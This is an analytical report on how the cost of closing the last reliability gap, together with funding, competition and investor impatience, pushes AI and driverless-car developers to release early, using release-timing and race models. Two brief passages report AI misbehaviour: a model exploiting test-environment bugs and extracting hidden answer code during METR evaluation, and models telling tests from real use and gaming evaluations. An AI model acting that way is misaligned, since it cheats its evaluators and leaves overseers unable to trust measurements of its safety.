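# How the cost of closing the last reliability gap pressures developers to ship

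## What the last reliability gap is and why closing it costs so much

In engineering, reliability is the share of occasions on which a system does its job, such as trips a car finishes without a crash or requests a web service answers correctly. Most new technologies work most of the time long before they work almost all of the time. The *reliability gap* is the difference between how often a system fails now and how often it can acceptably fail in its intended use. A chatbot that suggests recipes may have no gap, while closing the gap for a driverless taxi can take decades and billions of dollars. During those years, the developer has a product that performs very well in demonstrations but earns little or nothing and costs money every month.

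The worry is that a developer in that position will release the system anyway. *Early release* means putting a system into use before it meets the reliability standard that its developer, a regulator or its users had set. Releasing an imperfect product doesn't by itself count as early release, because every product is imperfect.

*Capital intensity* is how much money a developer must spend before its product earns anything. A company's *burn rate* is the cash it spends each month beyond what it takes in, and its *runway* is how long it can continue before the cash is gone. A company with $600 million in the bank and a burn rate of $50 million a month has a runway of one year. *Investor patience* is how long investors will wait to be paid, and the return they require for waiting. A *sunk cost* is money already spent that can't be recovered. Textbooks advise ignoring sunk costs because they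 are the same whatever the company does next.

### Building the next nine

Engineers count reliability in *nines*. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large web services, calculates that a service with four nines can be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year or, counting by requests, can fail up to 250 out of 2.5 million in a day.

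The best-known account of how much work each extra "nine" of reliability takes comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In a 2025 interview, he described a "march of nines", in which a demo that works 90% of the time is only the first nine and each further nine takes the same amount of work again. He roughly estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. Around 2014, he had taken a faultless demonstration ride through Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and thought the problem was nearly solved.

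In *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly reports the equal-work rule, that each nine takes as much work as the one before, as workplace folklore. He also reports that some technologists hold a harsher rule, that each nine takes ten times the time and money of the one before, which would make every step cost more than all the earlier steps together. Google warns that one increment of reliability may cost a hundred times the previous one. None of the three figures is backed by data, and they lead to very different forecasts. Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far, and he expects it to take another $25 billion and at least another decade before one person can look after 100,000 cars. Under the equal-work rule, the second $25 billion should buy as many nines as the first. If only one or two remain, Kelly is tacitly assuming that the cost per nine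 rises.

Each extra nine of reliability is expensive, Kelly argues, because more of the same effort does not reach it. Moving a web service from 99.9% to 99.99% takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring, new work habits and sometimes a new organisation, and colleagues can easily resist these changes because the present arrangement works so well. It also becomes harder to know what to fix. At 99%, engineers have many logged failures to study, but several nines later they have almost none and are designing for events that nobody has seen. Reliability work also takes engineers away from building features that customers would notice, according to Google's handbook.

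### Showing that the nine is there

A developer that has built a reliable enough system must still show that it is. The cost of showing this, the *demonstration cost*, follows from arithmetic, so it is much harder to dispute.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system as bad as *p* would manage it at most one time in twenty:

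(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Showing 99% reliability therefore takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials. These figures are minimums because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

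Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. That is about eight nines of reliability per mile, or about seven per ten-mile trip, so a claim of "99.9% reliable" means little without a unit. Dividing three by the death rate gives 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock all year at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

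A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a one-in-twenty chance of covering those miles without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The answer was 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles can be enough to test for those. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

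The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes during the test, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He still thinks the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. But developers revise their software constantly, and on a strict reading of that assumption, each revision resets the count to zero. Developers can use simulation or treat minor crashes as a proxy for fatal ones, but both require further assumptions.

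Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe through test driving before release. If proof requires hundreds of millions of miles, the affordable way to collect them is to carry paying customers, so even a developer who is neither greedy nor careless can end up making release part of the test.

### What a nine is worth

Each additional nine of reliability removes a tenth as much harm as the one before, but takes at least as much work. The table shows this for a product with a million uses, assuming, as Karpathy does, that every nine takes the same amount of work rather than more.

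| Step | Failures avoided per million uses | Clean trials to show it (95% confidence) | Building cost per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 90,000 | 299 | 1× |
| 99% to 99.9% | 9,000 | 2,995 | 10× |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 900 | 29,956 | 100× |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 90 | 299,572 | 1,000× |

If each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before, the values in the final column are 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. This increase is the root cause of the pressure to ship, whichever rule of thumb is right.

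Google's handbook includes the same calculation from the service owner's side. Suppose a service has $1 million in revenue and every request is worth the same. Going from three nines to four prevents 0.09% of requests from failing, which is worth $900. If the improvement costs more than that, Google advises against making it. The previous nine was worth $9,000, and the next is worth $90. Google's engineers therefore treat a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. This is sensible for a web page, because the user's own internet connection already loses between 0.01% and 1% of requests, and nobody will notice a server that does better.

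But the $900 includes only the operator's revenue. When a failure kills a pedestrian or destroys a customer's database, part of the damage is *external harm*, which falls on people other than the developer and its investors. The extra nine may be worth a great deal to those people but only $900 to the company that decides whether to pay for it. Google's handbook does distinguish failures by severity. It contrasts a contacts application that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would take the whole service down in the second case. But it justifies this by the loss of users' trust, which is a harm to Google.

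A developer has to build an extra nine of reliability only once, and every later use benefits. Over a billion uses, going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents 900,000 failures. A popular product can therefore afford reliability that a niche one cannot, but popularity tends to come after release.

Revenue can also arrive in jumps. In Kelly's sketch in *The Technium*, a self-driving car that is 90% reliable needs a minder in the seat, one at 99% needs its own remote minder, and at 99.9% one minder can watch six cars. The wage bill disappears only at the highest levels of reliability, so the profit in that business comes from the last nines. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a Princeton team of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for software. An AI system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because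 a person checks its output, but still be unacceptable on its own.

A developer in such a market has every reason to keep going, provided the money lasts. It has to pay for all the nines that earn nothing before it reaches the one that does, which is why runway and investor patience matter so much more there than in web hosting. (Software engineers have formal models of the best moment to stop testing, and those models turn on the same costs and benefits.)

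### Long tasks raise the bar

The newest commercial AI products are *agents*, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions on their own, such as searching, running code, or changing a booking. Small error rates compound over these actions. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the agent completes the task only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), even though 99% reliability per step can sound finished. At 99.9% per step the completion rate is 98%, and at 95% it is 36%. To complete 99% of such tasks, an agent needs about 99.95% reliability on every step.

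Real agents follow this formula only roughly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed as a law, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, mostly small or old ones, on artificial tasks. The compounding curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. When the task was to follow a hidden chain of links, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Accuracy per step also fell over a long run, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal's projections onto well-known benchmarks are less believable. The stated average of 0.61 per step, compounded over eight steps, gives about 2%, but the paper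 reports 42%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, but the three steadiest models stayed at or above 79% even on the longest tasks. The simple compounding formula can overestimate how often weaker agents succeed. It predicted that Qwen3 30B would succeed on 33.0% of long tasks, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%.

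### How far AI agents have got

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely used measurements. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *time horizon* at a given success rate as the length of task the model completes at that rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that both doubled about every seven months.

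Later figures show faster growth, but the gap is no smaller. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* tabulates METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 12.0 hours and 70 minutes. Across the six models in the table, the 50% horizon is about four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. The error bars are wide, and the range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. All six models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the table does not cover today's strongest systems.

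Metavert gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time as 129 days. At that pace, and with a steady ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, the sixfold gap amounts to a delay of about eleven months. Next year's best models will then succeed four times in five on tasks that today's best models complete half the time. But 80% is still short of 90%, the first "nine" of reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to look similar.

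Nobody has shown that METR's fitted curve holds at reliabilities of 99% and above. If it did, a sixfold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would make the 99% horizon nearly 400 times shorter than the 50% one, so models would handle tasks of a given length at 99% reliability about three years after they did at 50%. Each further nine would shorten the horizon by another factor of about twenty, adding about a year and a half to the delay. This equal delay for every nine matches Karpathy's rule, measured in calendar time, but it doesn't independently support the rule because it follows from the shape of the curve METR chose to fit. It does suggest that developers could wait for a better model instead of paying for the next nine or shipping without it, though only those with enough funding could afford to wait.

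The demonstration problem also affects AI agents, but unlike with cars, the obstacle is a shortage of test tasks rather than time, because thousands of agents can run in parallel. Metavert puts METR's suite at 228 tasks, and by the 3/*p* rule a perfect score on 228 separate tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.3%. Running each task many times adds limited evidence, because repeats of one task are far from independent trials. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks near its 50% horizon, succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Errors in the tests reduce the number of usable tasks further. Rabanser and colleagues had to discard 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in them.

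Cheating can also make reliability hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, but more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither number a robust measurement.

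The Princeton study measured more than the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks. They scored whether the agents gave the same result each time, coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and knew when they were likely to be wrong. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. The models handled faulty tools well but still had trouble with reworded instructions. Their stated confidence came much closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

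These scores are deliberately separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent. Failure rates did fall over the period as accuracy rose, but users' ability to predict and work around the remaining failures barely improved. That ability directly affects whether the human checker can be removed. The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

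### The money at stake

AI development has become one of the most capital-intensive undertakings in business. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the four largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, based on their own guidance as of the end of October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the annual figure is nearly three times the level of two years ago and that investors are watching for returns. The running total had passed $1 trillion by late July, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026).

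The companies have promised to spend more than they have spent so far. *عمالقة التكنولوجيا يرصدون 2.4 تريليون دولار لاستثمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), published at the end of July in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah), put the same four companies' future commitments at about $2.4 trillion. Google's parent Alphabet accounted for $902 billion, more than nine times its figure a year earlier. Meta had about $700 billion, roughly half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet begun and run for up to 30 years.

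These sums pay for buildings, chips and electricity, and most of that capacity would be useful at any level of reliability, so they don't measure the cost of reliability itself. The four companies also have large, profitable older businesses, so they aren't close to running out of money the way a startup can be. The figures matter because they show how much revenue the companies need. The trillion dollars already spent is sunk, and a clear-headed manager would ignore it when deciding whether to release a product. Payments on a lease that the company cannot cancel seem similar, because they fall due whether or not the product is ready. But the company still has to find the cash for them on particular dates, so they can add pressure to release even when nobody is making a mistake about sunk costs.

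### Does the cost cause early release?

All of this shows that developers have a motive to ship early, but not that they act on it. To establish that the motive affects their decisions, we would need to know whether the same company, with the same system, would have waited longer if the next nine of reliability had been cheaper or its investors more patient.

Nobody can directly observe whether the cost of closing the gap led a company to ship too early. A company short of cash may also have weaker engineers or face tougher competition, and any of these could produce a bad release. Companies' standards for release are often internal, so outsiders may not know whether a launch met them. Some launches that look premature may also be defensible, if the system already does more good than harm or if real use is the only affordable way to test it.

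Each kind of evidence supplies part of the answer. Economic models can show that financial pressure would lead to earlier release under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions fit any real company. Experimenters can vary sunk costs while holding everything else constant, though their volunteers usually have little to lose. Statisticians can compare hundreds of firms before and after a financial shock, but they need industries with long records of accidents and recalls, which frontier AI does not yet have. Crash investigations and company documents provide the most direct evidence about the decision to release, but they describe one company at a time, without a similar but better-funded company for comparison.

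## Models of when a developer stops testing and releases

Each additional month of testing removes some of a product's remaining faults but costs more money. In 1980, the software engineers Okumoto and Goel modeled when further testing is no longer worth its cost. Their model is a common starting point for software release planning, and it is simple enough to show where financial pressure enters the decision.

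### The Goel–Okumoto model

Take a program with *a* faults in it. Testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still there, so they find many at first and fewer as time goes on. If they find them at a rate of *b* per remaining fault per month, then by month *T* they have found

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

and a·e^(−bT) remain. On this curve every tenfold cut in the remaining faults takes the same time, ln(10)/*b*, which is Karpathy's equal-work rule in another form.

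Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, set out the costs. The developer pays *c1* for each fault it fixes before release, a larger amount *c2* for each one that surfaces afterwards, and *c3* for each month of testing. If the product stays in use long enough for every remaining fault to surface, the total is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

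In the original model, *c3* is only the cost of testing. A developer under financial pressure would add the other costs of a month's delay, such as interest on its debts and sales lost to competitors.

At time *T* testers are finding ab·e^(−bT) faults a month, and each one they find saves the developer c2 − c1. It pays to continue while that saving is larger than *c3*. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives the cheapest release date:

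T* = (1/b)·ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

Suppose the program has 1,000 faults, *b* is 0.1 a month, and a fault costs $10,000 to fix before release and $100,000 afterwards. At the start, testing saves $9 million a month. If waiting costs $1 million a month, the developer should keep testing until the saving has dropped to a ninth of its starting rate. That takes 22 months and leaves 111 faults in the product.

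| Monthly cost of waiting | Cost to the developer of a fault after release | Best release date | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | 22 months | 111 |
| $3 million | $100,000 | 11 months | 333 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | 14 months | 250 |
| $3 million | $50,000 | 3 months | 750 |
| $9 million | $100,000 | at once | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Putting T* back into the fault curve gives

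faults left at release = c3 / (b(c2 − c1))

so the number of faults that reach users rises in exact proportion to the monthly cost of waiting. Triple the cost and three times as many faults go out. The original number of faults has dropped out of the expression, which means that a buggier program needs longer testing but ships with the same number of faults. Money already spent doesn't appear either. A developer that followed the formula would choose the same date whether it had sunk $10 million or $10 billion into the product, so this pressure to ship doesn't depend on any mistake about sunk costs.

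In the third row of the table, the developer bears only half of the damage from a released fault. It ships eight months sooner and leaves more than twice as many faults. Compared with waiting the full 22 months, it saves itself about $2.6 million and costs other people about $6.9 million. The two pressures also multiply. A developer that faces the higher cost of waiting and bears half the damage ships after three months, with three-quarters of the faults remaining.

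The model contains no standard that the product has to meet, so none of these release dates counts as early on its own. If a regulator had set a limit of 111 faults, the developer paying $1 million a month would reach it on the day it wanted to ship. The developer paying $3 million a month would want to ship eleven months before reaching it.

### How far to trust the formula

The exact proportionality depends on the shape of the fault curve. Under the harsher rule that Kelly reports, in which each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as long as the one before, the remaining faults would fall roughly in inverse proportion to testing time. The number left at release would still rise with the cost of waiting, but only with its square root, so tripling the cost would raise the number of faults by about 73% instead of 200%.

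Other assumptions are harder to accept for AI. According to GeeksforGeeks' *Goel-Okumoto Model*, the model assumes that faults are independent, that engineers remove each one immediately, and that no repair introduces a new one. Retraining a neural network to correct one behaviour can easily change others. The model also assigns every fault the same cost. A single average can be reasonable for a spreadsheet program, but it is little use for a system in which most faults are trivial and one could kill somebody.

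There is little evidence that the formula works even for ordinary software. Nagaraju and Fiondella describe most formulas of this type as "either unused or untested". They replayed a real testing record of 397 faults using illustrative costs, and refitted the model at regular intervals as a project manager would. The formula first recommended release at 30,500 time units, but releasing at 79,397 would have cost the least. Release at the first recommendation would have cost 20.8% more than that minimum. Waiting another 20 checks, or 10,000 time units, would have cut the excess to about 5%.

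The comparison uses one data set and assumes that the 397 recorded faults were all there were. If there were more, the true best date would probably have been even later. The error matters because it favors early release. A manager in a hurry could have cited the formula in good faith and shipped after well under half the optimal testing time.

### Patching after release

In the Goel–Okumoto model, the developer decides once when to release, but in practice it can keep testing after release and send out repairs. If those repairs are cheap and the faults do little damage in the meantime, *c2* falls towards *c1* and the reason to wait disappears. In the example, if *c2* is $20,000, the developer does best to release on the first day, with all 1,000 faults, even when waiting costs only $1 million a month.

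*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that can patch its product after release. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers install it, so the company gains by releasing a buggier product early and fixing the bugs for everyone once the market has grown. In the 2006 version, a software monopolist ships a buggier product than a maker of physical goods with comparable costs, but spends more on support afterwards.

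Contrary to the worry about early release, a software monopolist in the model ships later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because the company cannot charge customers for all they would gain from having the product sooner. But Arora and colleagues found that when two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more patching later.

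That argument is a fair defence of shipping unfinished software to people who chose to buy it, because customers who expect bugs will pay less, so the seller bears at least part of their losses. But a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has not bought anything, and the car's maker loses no sale by ignoring the risk to that person, unless a court or regulator intervenes.

*c2* doesn't always predict behaviour, however. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 extension of this work, compares software that customers run on their own machines with software that the vendor runs for them, as most AI companies do with their models. The hosting vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects. In this model it does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them, whereas the table above would predict a later release. The hosting vendor also earns a larger profit,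 so delay costs it more, which may explain the difference. Making a company pay for more of the damage doesn't guarantee a later release if the same change also makes release more profitable.

Patches also have to reach the people who need them. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 1,593 security flaws on 8.4 million Windows computers, found that a machine could remain vulnerable after its owner had patched it, because another program contained a second copy of the faulty code. AI companies that host their own models can avoid this problem by updating the model on their servers, but companies that publish a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

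Even a perfect patch only prevents further damage. It can restore a crashed web page, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose illness a diagnostic system missed. The patching argument is therefore more convincing when a larger share of *c2* is repair work rather than injury.

### Rivals

So far *c3* has been fixed, but much of the cost of waiting depends on what competitors do. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, come close to measuring that part of the cost for frontier AI. They used weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to AI models and can switch between them by editing a single line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. From these data they estimate that a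 leading developer would lose about 16% of its share every month if it stopped releasing models.

That is a large penalty for delay, but it overstates the pressure on a whole company because OpenRouter attracts the customers who find it easiest to leave. Revenue on the marketplace was also growing so fast that the typical leading model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less, despite losing nearly all its share. A late developer can recover quickly, since a new leading model usually appears among an application's ten most-used models about a week after launch. The pressure also varies by use. A model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and 38 weeks in health, where mistakes can be much more harmful. Slow adoption in health may explain part of that difference.

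Zhang and colleagues also modelled the release decision. Each month, two developers choose whether to pay for a new release at the current frontier or let their existing model age. When a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, never in the same month as its rival. A planner who also counted the benefit to customers would release more often, and a cartel less often.

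Because this model includes no faults or harm, it assumes that every release is an improvement. Under that assumption, its result suggests that competition produces too few releases. If each release caused even a modest external harm, the planner would choose fewer releases, but developers would choose the same number.

The best-known model that includes danger is the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out its rules. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, where more safety makes disaster less likely. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. If disaster follows, every team gets nothing. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its rival has 0.7 and takes no precautions, the leader can win with any safety level below 0.2.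 If the two were equally capable, any precautions would put the first team behind its rival. Each team can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives the others more reason to do the same.

More competitors can increase the pressure to ship. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

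*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other, unlike the Armstrong race, in which everybody chooses once without seeing what the others do. Each company advances its technology until it decides to stop, and further progress risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company has reason to continue while the proportional gain in its profits from more progress exceeds the risk. For example, if another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 3%, it continues when the chance of disaster is 2%, but at 4% it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

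If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the gain equals the risk, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Both still go at least as far as a monopolist would. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each suspects the other would never stop, both may continue until the disaster happens.

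*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow deployment. In its model, the first of two companies to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe would hit both equally. Each company compares being first with being second. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, however large it is. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy even though the expected result is negative.

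The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a rival responds to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that stops can cause its rival to stop, which removes the danger. In Tan's, the rival will deploy anyway, so holding back only changes who wins. Which model fits AI developers better depends on whether developers can observe and believe each other's delays, a factual question that neither model can settle.

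Tan's cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whichever developer releases first. A developer that knew its system was more dangerous than its rival's would have a reason to wait, while one that believed it was more careful than its rival would have an extra reason to hurry. Every developer in a race could easily believe it was the more careful one.

These models also differ from Goel and Okumoto's in the source of the harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster results from developing the technology, not from using it, so their result concerns when to stop building more powerful systems and has little bearing on when to release a finished one. In Tan's model, the catastrophe follows deployment but harms both companies at once. Most failures of driverless cars or medical software instead hurt particular people, and the company responsible may have to pay while its rival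 benefits. Tan finds that private liability can remove the incentive to deploy too soon in the two-company race if it reaches twice the cost that the catastrophe imposes on each company. No court could collect such a sum after a true catastrophe, as Tan partly concedes, and limited liability would cap the payment far below it.

### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can also push towards safety if customers or regulators punish accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build products on one provider's language model. In the paper's example, the companies are travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, and both the agency and the provider can pay for more safety training to prevent this.

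The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more at its rivals' expense. By Tsoy's formulas, when three agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), each gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its own accident costs as the whole industry does. The difference comes out of its competitors' profits. The same business-stealing motive drives the races above, but here it increases spending on safety.

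Even in the theoretical model, fiercer competition can reduce total spending on safety because it shrinks the profits that make the spending worthwhile. The provider may also spend too little, because it must bargain with the agencies over fees and collects only part of what a safer model is worth to them. Frontier AI companies are in the provider's position whenever they sell other businesses access to their models.

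The result depends even more on who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, accidents hurt the agencies through lost reputation or fines. With the simplest version of the cost curve (β = 1), halving the share of the damage that falls on an agency cuts its preferred safety investment by 29%. If outsiders bore all the damage, the agency would invest nothing in safety. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main welfare measure does not count harm to consumers.

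Customers also have to be able to tell which product is safer. When showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, a travel agency is unlikely to notice whether its supplier has reached it. Safety spending is also different from patience, because a well-funded company could spend more on safety training and still release sooner. Still, Tsoy's model shows that competition's effect on safety depends on what customers can see and will pay for.

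### The case for releasing early

Most of the models above include the damage that a new product or technology could do, but few include the damage that continues because it hasn't been released. Kalra, co-author of the RAND mileage calculation, and David Groves tried to measure the damage from delay in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report on self-driving cars.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes how Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied when autonomous vehicles arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how fast they improved. One policy allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The alternatives waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy could save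 thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In the worst cases, Kalra and Groves estimate that waiting would lead to more than half a million additional deaths.

A small calculation shows why the result is so one-sided. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in 2015. If cars that are 10% safer did a fifth of all driving, they would prevent about 700 of those deaths a year. If the cars then improved at least as fast on the road as they would have in testing, they would reach the 90% mark no later than under the strict policy, and would already have saved lives for several years. Waiting is unlikely to save more lives unless early crashes slow the technology down, for example by provoking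 a ban, or the cars are less safe than everyone thought.

This argument is serious, and it has the same structure as the one about external harm. The people who die while a safer car sits in a test programme are outsiders too, and the developer's *c3* doesn't include their deaths. Suppose each month of delay in the earlier example costs the developer $1 million and the public another $2 million. The developer would still wait 22 months, although 11 would be better for the developer and the public combined. A developer can therefore release too late as well as too early, depending on whether more of the harm to outsiders comes from releasing or from waiting.

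Showing that a car is 10% safer takes far more driving than the distances from *Driving to Safety* given in the previous section. At the 2013 death rate, a fleet that was 10% safer would need about 25 billion miles for an even chance of showing it at 95% confidence. The 100 test cars in Kalra and Paddock's example would take over 1,100 years to drive that far. A fleet could show a difference in less serious crashes sooner, but that wouldn't establish a difference in deaths. In practice, a rule that allows release at 10% safer would allow it when the developer, or a regulator relying on the developer's data, believes the car is 10% safer, and a developer with six months of funding left has a strong reason to believe that.

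The comparison with human drivers also doesn't apply to every product. Self-driving cars replace human driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. A new chatbot or coding agent often replaces a person who was doing the job adequately, or nobody at all, and then delaying its release means losing convenience and revenue more than lives. For a medical system, the harm from delay depends on whether the patients would otherwise have seen a good doctor, a poor one or none.

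#### Faults that appear only in use

Testing cannot find every fault, because real users do things that testers never think of, but in the Goel–Okumoto model this does little to justify an earlier release. With a waiting cost of $1 million a month, making 100 of the 1,000 faults impossible to find in testing moves the best release date from 22 months to about 21, and the product ships with 211 faults instead of 111. The case for releasing early to learn from use becomes strong only if use also reveals faults faster or more cheaply than testing does, which is plausible for a service with millions of users and a good way of collecting their complaints.

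Hidden faults are a harder problem in AI systems. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence that a system is ready, and the faults that appear in use may be worse than those the testers fixed, though an advocate of early release can fairly argue that more months of the same testing would add little.

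Whether this favours release depends mostly on whether the developer can reverse it. According to the standard theory of irreversible investment, as Tan recounts it, waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more costly. A company can withdraw fifty taxis from one city in an afternoon, so it risks little by running them there to see how they perform. Developers can often learn much of what they need from a limited release like this. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a similar approach for AI models that could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. The developer gives defenders access first and weighs the length of their head start against the cost of delaying the public release.

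A limited release is a compromise between further testing and full release, but it helps much less when the developer is running out of money. Fifty taxis will reveal plenty of faults, but their fares won't cover the monthly cost of waiting.

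## Models of how funding changes the choice and what makes a promise credible

The Goel–Okumoto formula takes the monthly cost of waiting as given, but much of that cost depends on who financed the developer and on what terms. Two companies with the same product and faults can choose different release dates because one has shareholders who are willing to wait and the other has a loan due soon.

### Impatient investors

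Investors who require a return of 30% a year value $1 billion next year at $769 million today, so delaying a $1 billion payoff by a year costs them $231 million. For investors who require 8%, the same delay costs $74 million. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the number of faults at release rises in proportion to the cost of waiting, so the company whose investors require 30% releases with about three times as many faults, even if both companies have plenty of cash.

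A high required return also makes a developer give less weight to distant damage. A $100 million legal bill that arrives five years after release is equivalent to $68 million at release when discounted at 8% a year, but only $27 million at 30%. An impatient developer therefore loses more by waiting and has less reason to worry about faults that take years to cause harm.

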